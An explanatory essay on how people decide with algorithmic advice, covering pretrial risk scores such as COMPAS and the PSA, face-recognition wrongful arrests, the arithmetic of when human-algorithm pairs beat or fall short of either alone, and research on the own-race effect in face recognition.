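# Human judgement with algorithmic advice: errors in face recognition and in predicting reoffending

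## Two tasks and the terms used to score them

In human judgement with algorithmic advice, software supplies an answer or a score, which a person can follow or reject when making the final decision. Judges work this way when they decide whom to release before trial, as do police officers when software proposes a name for a face on a security camera. Agencies that adopt this arrangement usually hope for complementarity, which means that the person and the algorithm together are more accurate than either alone. Studies more often find that people with advice do worse than the algorithm alone, and sometimes no better than they would without advice.

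One body of research grew out of the own-race effect, the finding that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Another concerns recidivism, or reoffending, which means a new offence by someone already arrested or convicted.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts about patients, students and parolees with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of about twenty studies. Later reviews agreed, and agencies that use risk tools cite them. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), a manual for judges and lawyers, cites a 2006 meta-analysis for the claim that statistical tools predict better. It then adds, without a citation, that professional judgement combined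 with the tool "will provide the best understanding of the individual". Research on pilots gives some reason to doubt that. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pilots using automated aids in flight simulators sometimes missed problems the aid failed to report, and sometimes acted on warnings that their other instruments contradicted. The researchers called this automation bias.

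### A judge with a risk score

At a first hearing, a judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge receives a risk score, a number or category computed from recorded facts to estimate the person's chance of reoffending or missing court.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) investigated the use of COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked how many faced new charges over the next two years. The article describes Brisha Borden, whom COMPAS rated high risk, with a score of 8 out of 10, after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter that were sitting outside. She did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputes ProPublica's analysis.

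COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions and dates from 1998. The company's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the main ingredients of its general recidivism scale as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The scale's developers built it to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. For the separate scale of violent recidivism the guide sets out the formula, though not the weights (each *w* is a different number):

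risk = − *w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of non-compliance

The software then ranks the total against a "norm group" of other offenders and reports which tenth, or decile, it falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An 8 means that roughly 70% of the norm group scored lower, not that the offender has an 80% chance of reoffending. If the norm group were unusually violent, even a low decile could go with a substantial risk.

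The results can look odd to a person who knows the case. The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51 with five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences. He is in decile 3 because of his age and because he was first arrested at 33. The same man would be in decile 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The guide says that staff should disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and that they are encouraged to override it, meaning to depart from the tool's recommendation.

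The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is shorter and much more open. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors it uses:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- any other charge pending at the time
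- past misdemeanour convictions
- past felony convictions
- past violent convictions
- missed court dates in the last two years
- missed court dates before that
- any past sentence to incarceration

Each factor is worth a number of points that depends on the outcome being predicted. The score for missing court uses four factors and the score for a new arrest uses seven, and both scores run from 1 to 6. A yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest uses five factors. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids users from merging the three results into one. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, and the judge is free to ignore it.

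These tools are simpler than their common label, AI, suggests, and much of their arithmetic would fit on a sheet of paper. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe COMPAS as approximately a linear additive model and the PSA's weights as rounded results of an ordinary regression.

### An officer with a match

In August 2024 Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, on suspicion of attempting to lure a child. The incident happened at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home, and he had nothing to do with it. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group,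 represents him. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a lineup, and the police got a warrant based on those two pieces of evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology, including Dillon's.

The Dillon case involves two abilities that are easily confused. An officer who compares the surveillance still with Dillon's photograph is doing face matching, which means deciding whether two images, both in view, show the same person. The restaurant employee had to rely on face memory, comparing a photograph with a face seen earlier. The lineup was not an independent check on the software's match. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man on camera, so a witness could easily make the same mistake.

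*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these algorithms, describes the steps in face recognition. The software first finds and aligns the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers meant to capture identity. A comparator computes a similarity score from two templates, and the software declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy.

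Raising the threshold makes an algorithm less likely to return the wrong person but more likely to miss the right one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gives error rates for searches of about 180,000 images by an algorithm the British Home Office planned to use. With the threshold at 2010, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database returned someone. At 7727, 5% of searches for people who were in it failed to return them. Between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm made neither error. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and stills from a restaurant camera often aren't.

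The risk of a false match also depends on how many comparisons the software makes. In a one-to-one check, such as at a passport gate, it compares a traveller with a single stored photograph. In a database search, it compares one image with everybody on file. Suppose the threshold lets through one wrong pair in a million. At the passport gate, the risk is negligible. In a search of 180,000 photographs, if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000, or about 16%. A search of a gallery of 12 million, the size Grother uses for his demonstrations, would produce about twelve false matches on average. Database searches therefore need a higher threshold to keep the risk of a false match equally low.

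Many police searches apply no threshold. In these searches, which Grother calls "investigation", the software returns the highest-scoring candidates, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. The list always has a top candidate, even when the wanted person is not in the database.

A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes the 2023 arrest of Jason Killinger after a casino's system flagged him as a possible match, reportedly at 100 percent, to someone banned for falling asleep on the premises. The scale of the score also depends on the vendor. When Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one company's algorithm scored them 6803.72 and another's 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches.

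Official rules tend to treat a match as a lead. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' model policy (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in the same state held that the constitution forbids arrests on an uncorroborated match. On paper, then, the officer makes the decision with advice from software, as a judge does when given a prediction of reoffending.

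### Counting right and wrong answers

In an invented example, a court releases 100 people, 30 of whom reoffend. A tool rates 40 of the 100 as high risk. Real tools perform roughly like this one.

| | Reoffended (30) | Did not reoffend (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool said high risk (40) | 20 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Tool said low risk (60) | 10 false negatives | 50 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, here 30%. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 70% (20 plus 50 out of 100). A false positive is a "yes" that should have been a "no", and a false negative is the reverse. In face matching, a false positive is a declared match between two different people, as happened to Dillon.

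An error rate depends on which group it is a share of. In the table, 29% of the people who did not reoffend got the high-risk label (20 of 70), but 50% of the people with the high-risk label did not reoffend (20 of 40). Real figures resemble the second number. In a study of COMPAS in New York State by DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, the rearrest rate was 16.9% in the low-risk group, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high. Nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest, so a case like Borden's is ordinary even when the tool works as intended.

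An accuracy of 70% is no better than predicting "no" for everybody in the table would achieve. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the outcome gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if only 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right 95% of the time. But it identifies no reoffenders. A tool that caught four of the five reoffenders in every 100 people and wrongly flagged ten of the other 95 would be far more useful, though its accuracy would be only 89%.

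Researchers who study face matching get round this with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. (In medicine "sensitivity" means something else, the share of true cases a test catches.) The criterion, *c*, is the person's leaning towards one answer. Both come from the hit rate *H*, the share of true cases that got a "yes", and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of the other cases that got one:

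*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, *H* is 67% and *F* is 29%, with *z* values of 0.43 and −0.57. These give a *d′* of 1.00, where 0 would mean guessing, and a *c* of 0.07, which is a very slight leaning towards "no".

A judge with the same *d′* but a *c* of −0.5 is much readier to say "yes". This judge catches 25 of the 30 reoffenders but also flags 35 of the 70 others, so accuracy drops to 60% even though the ability to tell the cases apart is the same. Advice can change either *d′* or *c*, and accuracy alone does not show which one changed.

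Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, some of which commercial algorithms had wrongly scored as matches. The volunteers answered "same" for 67% of the pairs that showed one person and for 21% of the hardest pairs that showed different people. These rates give a *d′* of 1.24 and a *c* of 0.18, which indicate moderate ability and some reluctance to declare a match. Only three of each volunteer's twelve pairs showed the same person, so somebody who always answered "different" would have been 75% accurate with a *d′* of zero.

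Studies of risk tools more often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DCJS found an AUC of 0.71 for COMPAS, so a randomly chosen person who was rearrested would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not about 71 times in 100. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tools. But it measures only ranking, so halving everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged.

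### When the right answer exists

When somebody judges whether two photographs show the same person, the correct answer already exists. The National Physical Laboratory could score every search because it knew the identities of its volunteer test subjects. It may also be possible to establish the truth in a police case. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky lawsuit, got the charges dropped by showing that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque.

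The judge must decide before any reoffending happens, and the later record of it is incomplete. The PSA predicts a new arrest, so an undetected offence counts as no reoffending, and the arrest of an innocent person counts as reoffending. Definitions also vary. The original COMPAS scale covered any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, while the Michigan Department of Corrections uses scales for felony arrests within three. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done on release.

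## When a person with advice does worse than one or both alone

Researchers who know the right answers can measure the accuracy of the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person after seeing the algorithm's advice. Many studies leave out the algorithm's accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the person with advice did worse than the algorithm alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and people who saw the algorithm's answers 69%. The advice helped people, but a website removing fake reviews would have done better to use the algorithm alone. The same experimenters also asked people to classify photographs of birds, again with an algorithm that was right 73% of the time. People were right 81%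 of the time alone and 90% with advice.

### Three benchmarks

Write *h* for the person's unaided accuracy, *a* for the algorithm's, and *j* for the joint accuracy of the person with advice. In symbols, complementarity means

*j* > max(*h*, *a*)

A court gains accuracy by giving its judges a risk score if *j* is above *h*, and loses accuracy by letting them overrule the score if *j* is below *a*. With advice, the people classifying birds were more accurate than they or the algorithm were alone, while the readers of hotel reviews improved only on their own unaided accuracy. A pair can also do worse than either alone, with *j* below both *h* and *a*. The court would then make fewer errors if it dropped either the score or the judge.

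Not all researchers use "complementarity" this way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines it as better decisions than "without human involvement", which compares *j* only with *a*. If the bird classifiers had dropped from 81% to 78% on seeing the advice, they would have failed the stricter definition but still met this one, because the algorithm scored 73%.

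### The arithmetic of taking advice

In some tasks, a person chooses between two possible answers, such as "same person" and "different people", and then sees the algorithm's answer. If people always keep their answer when the algorithm agrees, the advice can change the result only when the two disagree. In every disagreement, exactly one of them is right.

Let *A* be the share of cases that only the algorithm gets right, and *H* the share that only the person gets right. The algorithm's accuracy is therefore *h* + *A* − *H*. Let *r_c* be how often the person adopts the advice when it is correct and their own answer is wrong. Let *r_w* be how often they adopt it when it is wrong and their own answer is correct. Then

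*j* = *h* + *r_c* × *A* − *r_w* × *H*

A person's accuracy with advice is their unaided accuracy, plus the share of cases in which right advice corrects their wrong answer, minus the share in which wrong advice replaces their right one. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own answer would have been right, and *r_w* is its rate. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice in favour of one's own wrong answer, and its rate is 1 − *r_c*. Experimenters often report the same quantities under other names. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, RAIR is *r_c* and RSR is 1 − *r_w*.

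Suppose a person who is right 75% of the time and an algorithm that is right 90% of the time judge the same 1,000 cases. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is as accurate on the cases the algorithm gets wrong as on the rest.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 75 (*H*) |
| Person wrong | 225 (*A*) | 25 |

If the person follows the advice in 60% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, they correct 135 errors and introduce 45. The pair gets 750 + 135 − 45 = 840 cases right, which is 90 more than the person alone and 60 fewer than the algorithm alone.

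The missing 60 come from the 120 cases in which the person overrides the algorithm, because they are right in only 30 of them. To beat the algorithm, they would have to be right in more than half. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this holds generally. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person and the person keeps the answers it agrees with, the pair does better than either alone if and only if most overrides are right. The classic example of a good override comes from Meehl. A formula may predict someone's weekly trip to the cinema very well, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it.

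The 840 lies between 750 and 900 because the two adoption rates are equal. Call the common rate *r*, and the formula becomes

*j* = *h* + *r* × (*A* − *H*) = (1 − *r*) × *h* + *r* × *a*

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it must lie between them. A person who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be exactly halfway. A pair can therefore do worse than the algorithm simply because the person cannot tell good advice from bad, which is also the main difficulty in face matching.

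People can also do worse than an algorithm because they override it too often. An algorithm that is 90% accurate is wrong in 10% of cases, so a person can correctly override it in at most 10% of cases. Somebody who overrides it in more than 20% of cases must therefore be wrong in most of those overrides, and will do worse than the algorithm however good their judgement is. Schoeffer and colleagues derive this limit on overrides for any level of accuracy. For an algorithm that is 70% accurate, the limit is 60% of cases.

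The assumption that the two err independently is a simplification. If the person also got every one of the algorithm's 100 errors wrong, *H* would be zero and the pair could not score above 900, however well the person chose between the two answers. If the two never erred on the same case, a person who always chose correctly between them could reach 1,000. Adopting 60% of all advice gives 840 in both situations, because *A* − *H* is always 150. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting tests, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors that complementarity requires. Prompts meant to make the models' errors differ more from people's had limited effect.

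### How a pair falls below both

Now suppose the person and the algorithm are each right 70% of the time, again with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, *A* and *H* are both 210. Suppose also that when they disagree, the person switches to the algorithm's answer 30% of the time if it is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. The person gains 63 correct answers and loses 105, which leaves 658. Either alone would have got 700.

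A person with advice can do worse than both the person alone and the advice alone only if wrong advice persuades at a higher rate than right advice (*r_w* > *r_c*). If the two rates are equal, the accuracy of the person with advice lies between the other two accuracies, and raising *r_c* from there can only add right answers.

A higher *r_w* is not always enough, however. In the earlier example, with the person at 75% and the algorithm at 90%, adoption rates of 30% and 50% would give 780, which is still better than the person alone. Right advice has three times as many chances to help there as wrong advice has to harm, so wrong advice would have to be more than three times as persuasive. In general, the pair does worse than both when

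(1 − *r_w*) / (1 − *r_c*) < *A* / *H* < *r_w* / *r_c*

Reversing both inequality signs in the same expression gives the condition for complementarity. When the two parties are equally accurate, *A*/*H* is 1, which satisfies one of the two conditions whenever the adoption rates differ. This is partly the reason for the advice to pair people with algorithms of similar accuracy.

Wrong advice could be more persuasive than right advice if the algorithm's errors tend to look plausible, as the match with Robert Dillon did. An officer leaning slightly towards rejecting such a match might accept it after learning that the software had proposed it.

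Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's can do worse than either alone, even when both are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the cases to which they give a 40% chance turn out positive. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for turning calibrated forecasters' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or trusting the most confident forecaster. They prove that any such rule does worse than the least accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same forecaster. The only exception is that the rule may defer to another forecaster who is completely certain.

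A small invented case shows how this can happen. A person and an algorithm estimate the chance of reoffending for 120 people:

| Number of people | Person's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Number who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Suppose a person and an algorithm are both calibrated. Each gives 100 people a 90% chance of reoffending, of whom 90 reoffend, and 20 people a 40% chance, of whom 8 do. If each predicts "yes" above 50%, each is right about 102 of the 120 people, or 85%. They disagree about 20 people, each giving 10 of them a 90% chance and the other 10 a 40% chance, and none of the 20 reoffends. Averaging the two estimates gives all 20 a 65% chance and therefore a wrong "yes", so the average is right about only 92 of the 120 people, or 77%. Trusting the more confident party gives the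 same result. Calibration measures how reliable a 90% estimate is overall, but not how reliable it is when the other party disagrees.

Peng and colleagues see two ways to avoid this problem, which are to have independent errors or past data on who tends to be right in which disagreements. A judge with a risk score usually has neither. However, the theorem shows only that bad situations exist for every such rule, not that they are common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when to expect them. In this model, weak advice can leave people worse off because misusing it does more harm than the advice does good. The more the algorithm's information overlaps with the person's, the narrower the range of algorithms that can produce complementarity.

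### What experiments find on average

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* is the largest to cover experiments that measured accuracy for a person alone, an algorithm alone and a person with the algorithm's advice. It includes 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, the review uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

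| People with AI compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The review's discussion states the main result loosely when it says that the combined groups "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone". A reader could easily take this to mean worse than both, but the figure behind it, −0.23, compares the pair with whichever party was better in the experiment. On average, pairs did far better than the worse party.

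Results also varied widely around the average. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the pair did better than either party alone. Comparing the pair with the better party is also a little harsh, because when the two are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably been lucky. The +0.64 may be too high, because there were signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

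Two factors made a clear difference to the comparison with the better party:

- **Type of task.** Pairs lost ground when they had to choose between options or give a number (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (+0.19), although with only 34 comparisons it was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.
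- **Who was better alone.** When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (−0.54).

Judging faces and predicting reoffending are both decision tasks, the kind that showed losses. The shortfall also varied with the type of model. It was −0.59 for simple statistical models, which include most risk scores, and −0.02 for deep learning, which includes face recognition. These groups of experiments also differ in other ways, so the type of model may not be the cause.

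Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters who is better alone because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. The results for hotel reviews and birds fit this idea. But a simpler explanation is that people mostly stick to their own answers. Suppose they adopt right advice 35% of the time and wrong advice 15% of the time. By the condition above, they do better with advice than either party alone when *A*/*H* is between about 0.43 and 1.31. That range covers many cases in which the person is better alone and few in which the algorithm is. They would therefore show the pattern in the review even if they were equally good at judging advice in every task.

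Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The adoption rates here are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
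| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Right advice was more persuasive than wrong advice in all seven studies, and clinicians with advice never did worse than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. They beat both in three studies, the same three in which the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The bleeding, small bowel and colitis studies were parts of one project with 274 clinicians, who adopted right advice at nearly the same rate in each. They were somewhat worse at resisting wrong advice about colitis, yet colitis was the only one of the three tasks in which they beat the AI after seeing its advice,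 because they were already more accurate than the AI without it.

Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts do not fit this explanation very well. In those four studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. Clinicians did worse than the AI because, when they were wrong at first, they also rejected most of its good advice. The studies' design may partly explain this, since people who have already committed to an answer tend to stay with it.

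The counts also support the assumption that people keep an answer when the advice agrees with it. In five of the studies, clinicians changed an answer that the advice agreed with in no more than 1.5% of decisions. The figure was 4% in the colorectal study and 9% in the spinal X-ray study. The assumption is less safe when there are more than two possible answers, because the final answer can differ from both the person's first answer and the advice, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

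A newer synthesis found similar averages for generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than unaided people (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 comparisons that included the AI's performance alone, less than a tenth of the total. Without the most unusual experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

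Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had a similar result, but from only four comparisons. Neither analysis shows that dividing the work caused the improvement. The new analysis covers only generative AI, so it does not directly apply to risk scores or face recognition. It does suggest that the shortfall persists with more capable AI.

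In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made 32% of those better estimates worse. On average, people with advice still did better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm.

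### Aims other than accuracy

People want more from a decision than accuracy. A judge is accountable for a ruling and can give reasons for it, and a defendant can contest those reasons on appeal. Sentencing also involves values that no forecast contains, such as retribution and deterrence, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. They also describe the choice of where "high risk" begins as normative. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant facing a trivial charge may agree with the forecast but think jail would be disproportionate. Researchers would then be wrong to count the release as a failed prediction.

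Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 errors in 1,000 face comparisons, 20 of which lead to wrongful arrests. An officer with the algorithm's advice makes 160 errors, 5 of which lead to wrongful arrests. If a wrongful arrest is more than five times as bad as any other error, the officer's errors do less harm overall, even though there are more of them. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but very harmful mistakes.

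So a person advised by an algorithm may still be the right arrangement even if the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, and in some settings the law requires a person to decide. In those settings, the advised person should be compared with an unaided one. A judge without a risk score is just as accountable as a judge with one, and a defendant can contest the ruling just as easily. Accountability is therefore no reason to keep a score that makes the judge's decisions worse.

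The objection also does not support the common claim that a human reviewer will catch the algorithm's mistakes. That claim is about accuracy, and an agency can test it by counting how many overrides were right. The appeal to values is also weaker where the law requires little more than a forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions in which the judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The appeal is weaker still in face matching, where values affect where to set the threshold and what the police may do with a match, but not whether two photographs show the same man.

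## The own-race effect in people and in face recognition algorithms

Because of the own-race effect, how well someone recognises a man's face depends partly on whether they share his race.

A murder case in Florida prompted some of the early research on the own-race effect. Five White witnesses identified five Black men, later known as the Quincy Five, as having taken part in a deadly robbery in Tallahassee. No forensic evidence tied the men to the scene. Courts had already convicted two of them when investigators working for the defence found the three real culprits. At one of the trials, a psychologist offered to testify about the errors people make in recognising faces of another race. The court refused, partly because hardly anyone had studied the subject. John Brigham, one of the psychologist's colleagues, was still studying the effect thirty years later.

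### The size of the effect

Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, averaged results from 91 samples, totalling almost 5,000 participants. In most of the experiments, participants studied a series of faces, typically for about three seconds each. They then saw a mixture of old and new faces and said which ones they had seen before. A hit is an old face correctly recognised, and a false alarm is a new face mistaken for an old one.

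The table gives the difference between own-race and other-race faces as an effect size, on the scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Other-race faces get | All participants | White | Black | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hits | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| More false alarms | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| A more lenient criterion | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.21 |

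In the review, participants' odds of recognising a face they had seen before were 1.4 times as high if the face was of their own race. Their odds of mistaking a new face for one they had seen were 1.56 times as high if it was of another race. The effect was larger when participants had less time to study each face.

False alarms matter most in a police case because they can lead a witness to pick out an innocent person. They can also account for most of the own-race effect. *Recognizing Emily and Latisha* reports an experiment with 432 participants in which the difference between White and Black faces was 0.68 for false alarms and 0.13 for hits.

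Lee and Penrod's *Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification* (2022) covered 159 articles published between 1969 and 2021. A three-level analysis accounts for results from the same study tending to be similar. The review found moderate effects in the same directions, with more hits, fewer false alarms, higher sensitivity and a stricter criterion for own-race faces. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues report in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* that the review had nearly 25,000 participants and that the effect was about as large as in 2001.

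Most studies use photographs and short delays, but the effect also appears in lineups. Voss, Corser and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Handedness Consistency*, showed 174 White and 41 Black participants two faces, one of each race, and later tested them with two lineups. The odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times as high for the face of the participant's own race as for the other face.

The effect varies between pairs of groups. In Lee and Penrod's data, Asian participants had no significant difficulty with Hispanic faces, and neither did Hispanic participants with Asian faces. The 30 White participants in *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent* were worse with Chinese faces but not with African ones. About 59% of the studies in the 2022 review had White participants, who tend to show the largest effect, so the overall average describes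 them best.

### Worse discrimination or a greater readiness to say yes

A higher false alarm rate for other-race faces can mean that people are worse at telling those faces apart, or that they are more willing to say "seen before". Sensitivity (*d′*) measures the first and the criterion (*c*) measures the second. The figures below are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
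|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-race faces | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Other-race faces, lower sensitivity only | 73% | 27% | 1.23 | 0 |
| Other-race faces, more lenient criterion only | 86% | 27% | 1.68 | −0.23 |
| Other-race faces, both changes | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The false alarm rate is 27% whether only sensitivity or only the criterion changes, so a researcher needs the hit rate to tell the two apart. In the last row, the hit rate is the same as for own-race faces, so a researcher who looked only at hits would conclude that race made no difference.

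The distinction also matters for remedies, because telling people to be more careful with other-race faces might move their criterion back to zero but would not help them tell the faces apart. In the last row, moving the criterion to zero would cut false alarms from 35% to 27%, but it would also cut hits from 80% to 73%.

The evidence points mainly to lower sensitivity. In the 2001 review, the race of the face accounted for 15% of the variability in sensitivity and 1% of the variability in the criterion. Few of the studies reported a criterion, so Meissner and Brigham mostly calculated it from average hit and false alarm rates.

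### From memory to matching

Most of this research concerns memory for faces, which the restaurant employee in the Dillon case had to rely on. An officer comparing two photographs can see both at once, so the own-race effect would not affect the officer if it came entirely from forgetting.

In *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) gave matching tests to 70 Asian and 70 White participants. Each test had 45 pairs showing the same person and 45 showing two different people. The last two columns are calculated from the average scores.

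| Faces | Participants | Right on "same" pairs | Right on "different" pairs | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Asian | 68% | 75% | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Asian | White | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| White | White | 74% | 79% | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| White | Asian | 69% | 75% | 1.17 | 0.09 |

On the Asian faces, White participants had less than half the sensitivity of Asian participants but almost the same criterion, so the own-race effect here was almost entirely a difference in sensitivity.

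The table also shows why experiments need participants of both races. The Asian participants did about equally well on both sets of faces, so testing them alone would have shown almost no own-race effect. Testing only the White participants would have shown a very large one. The pairs of Asian faces were probably harder. An experiment with a single group cannot separate the effect of the viewer's race from the difficulty of the pictures, and several studies of face matching have this flaw.

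In a second task, participants sorted photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. White participants made an average of 5.8 piles for White faces and 7.5 for Asian faces. Asian participants made an average of 5.3 piles for Asian faces and 6.5 for White faces. Both groups also put different people into the same pile more often when the faces were of the other race. Viewers are therefore more likely to mistake different people of another race for the same person, and also more likely to miss that two photographs show the same person.

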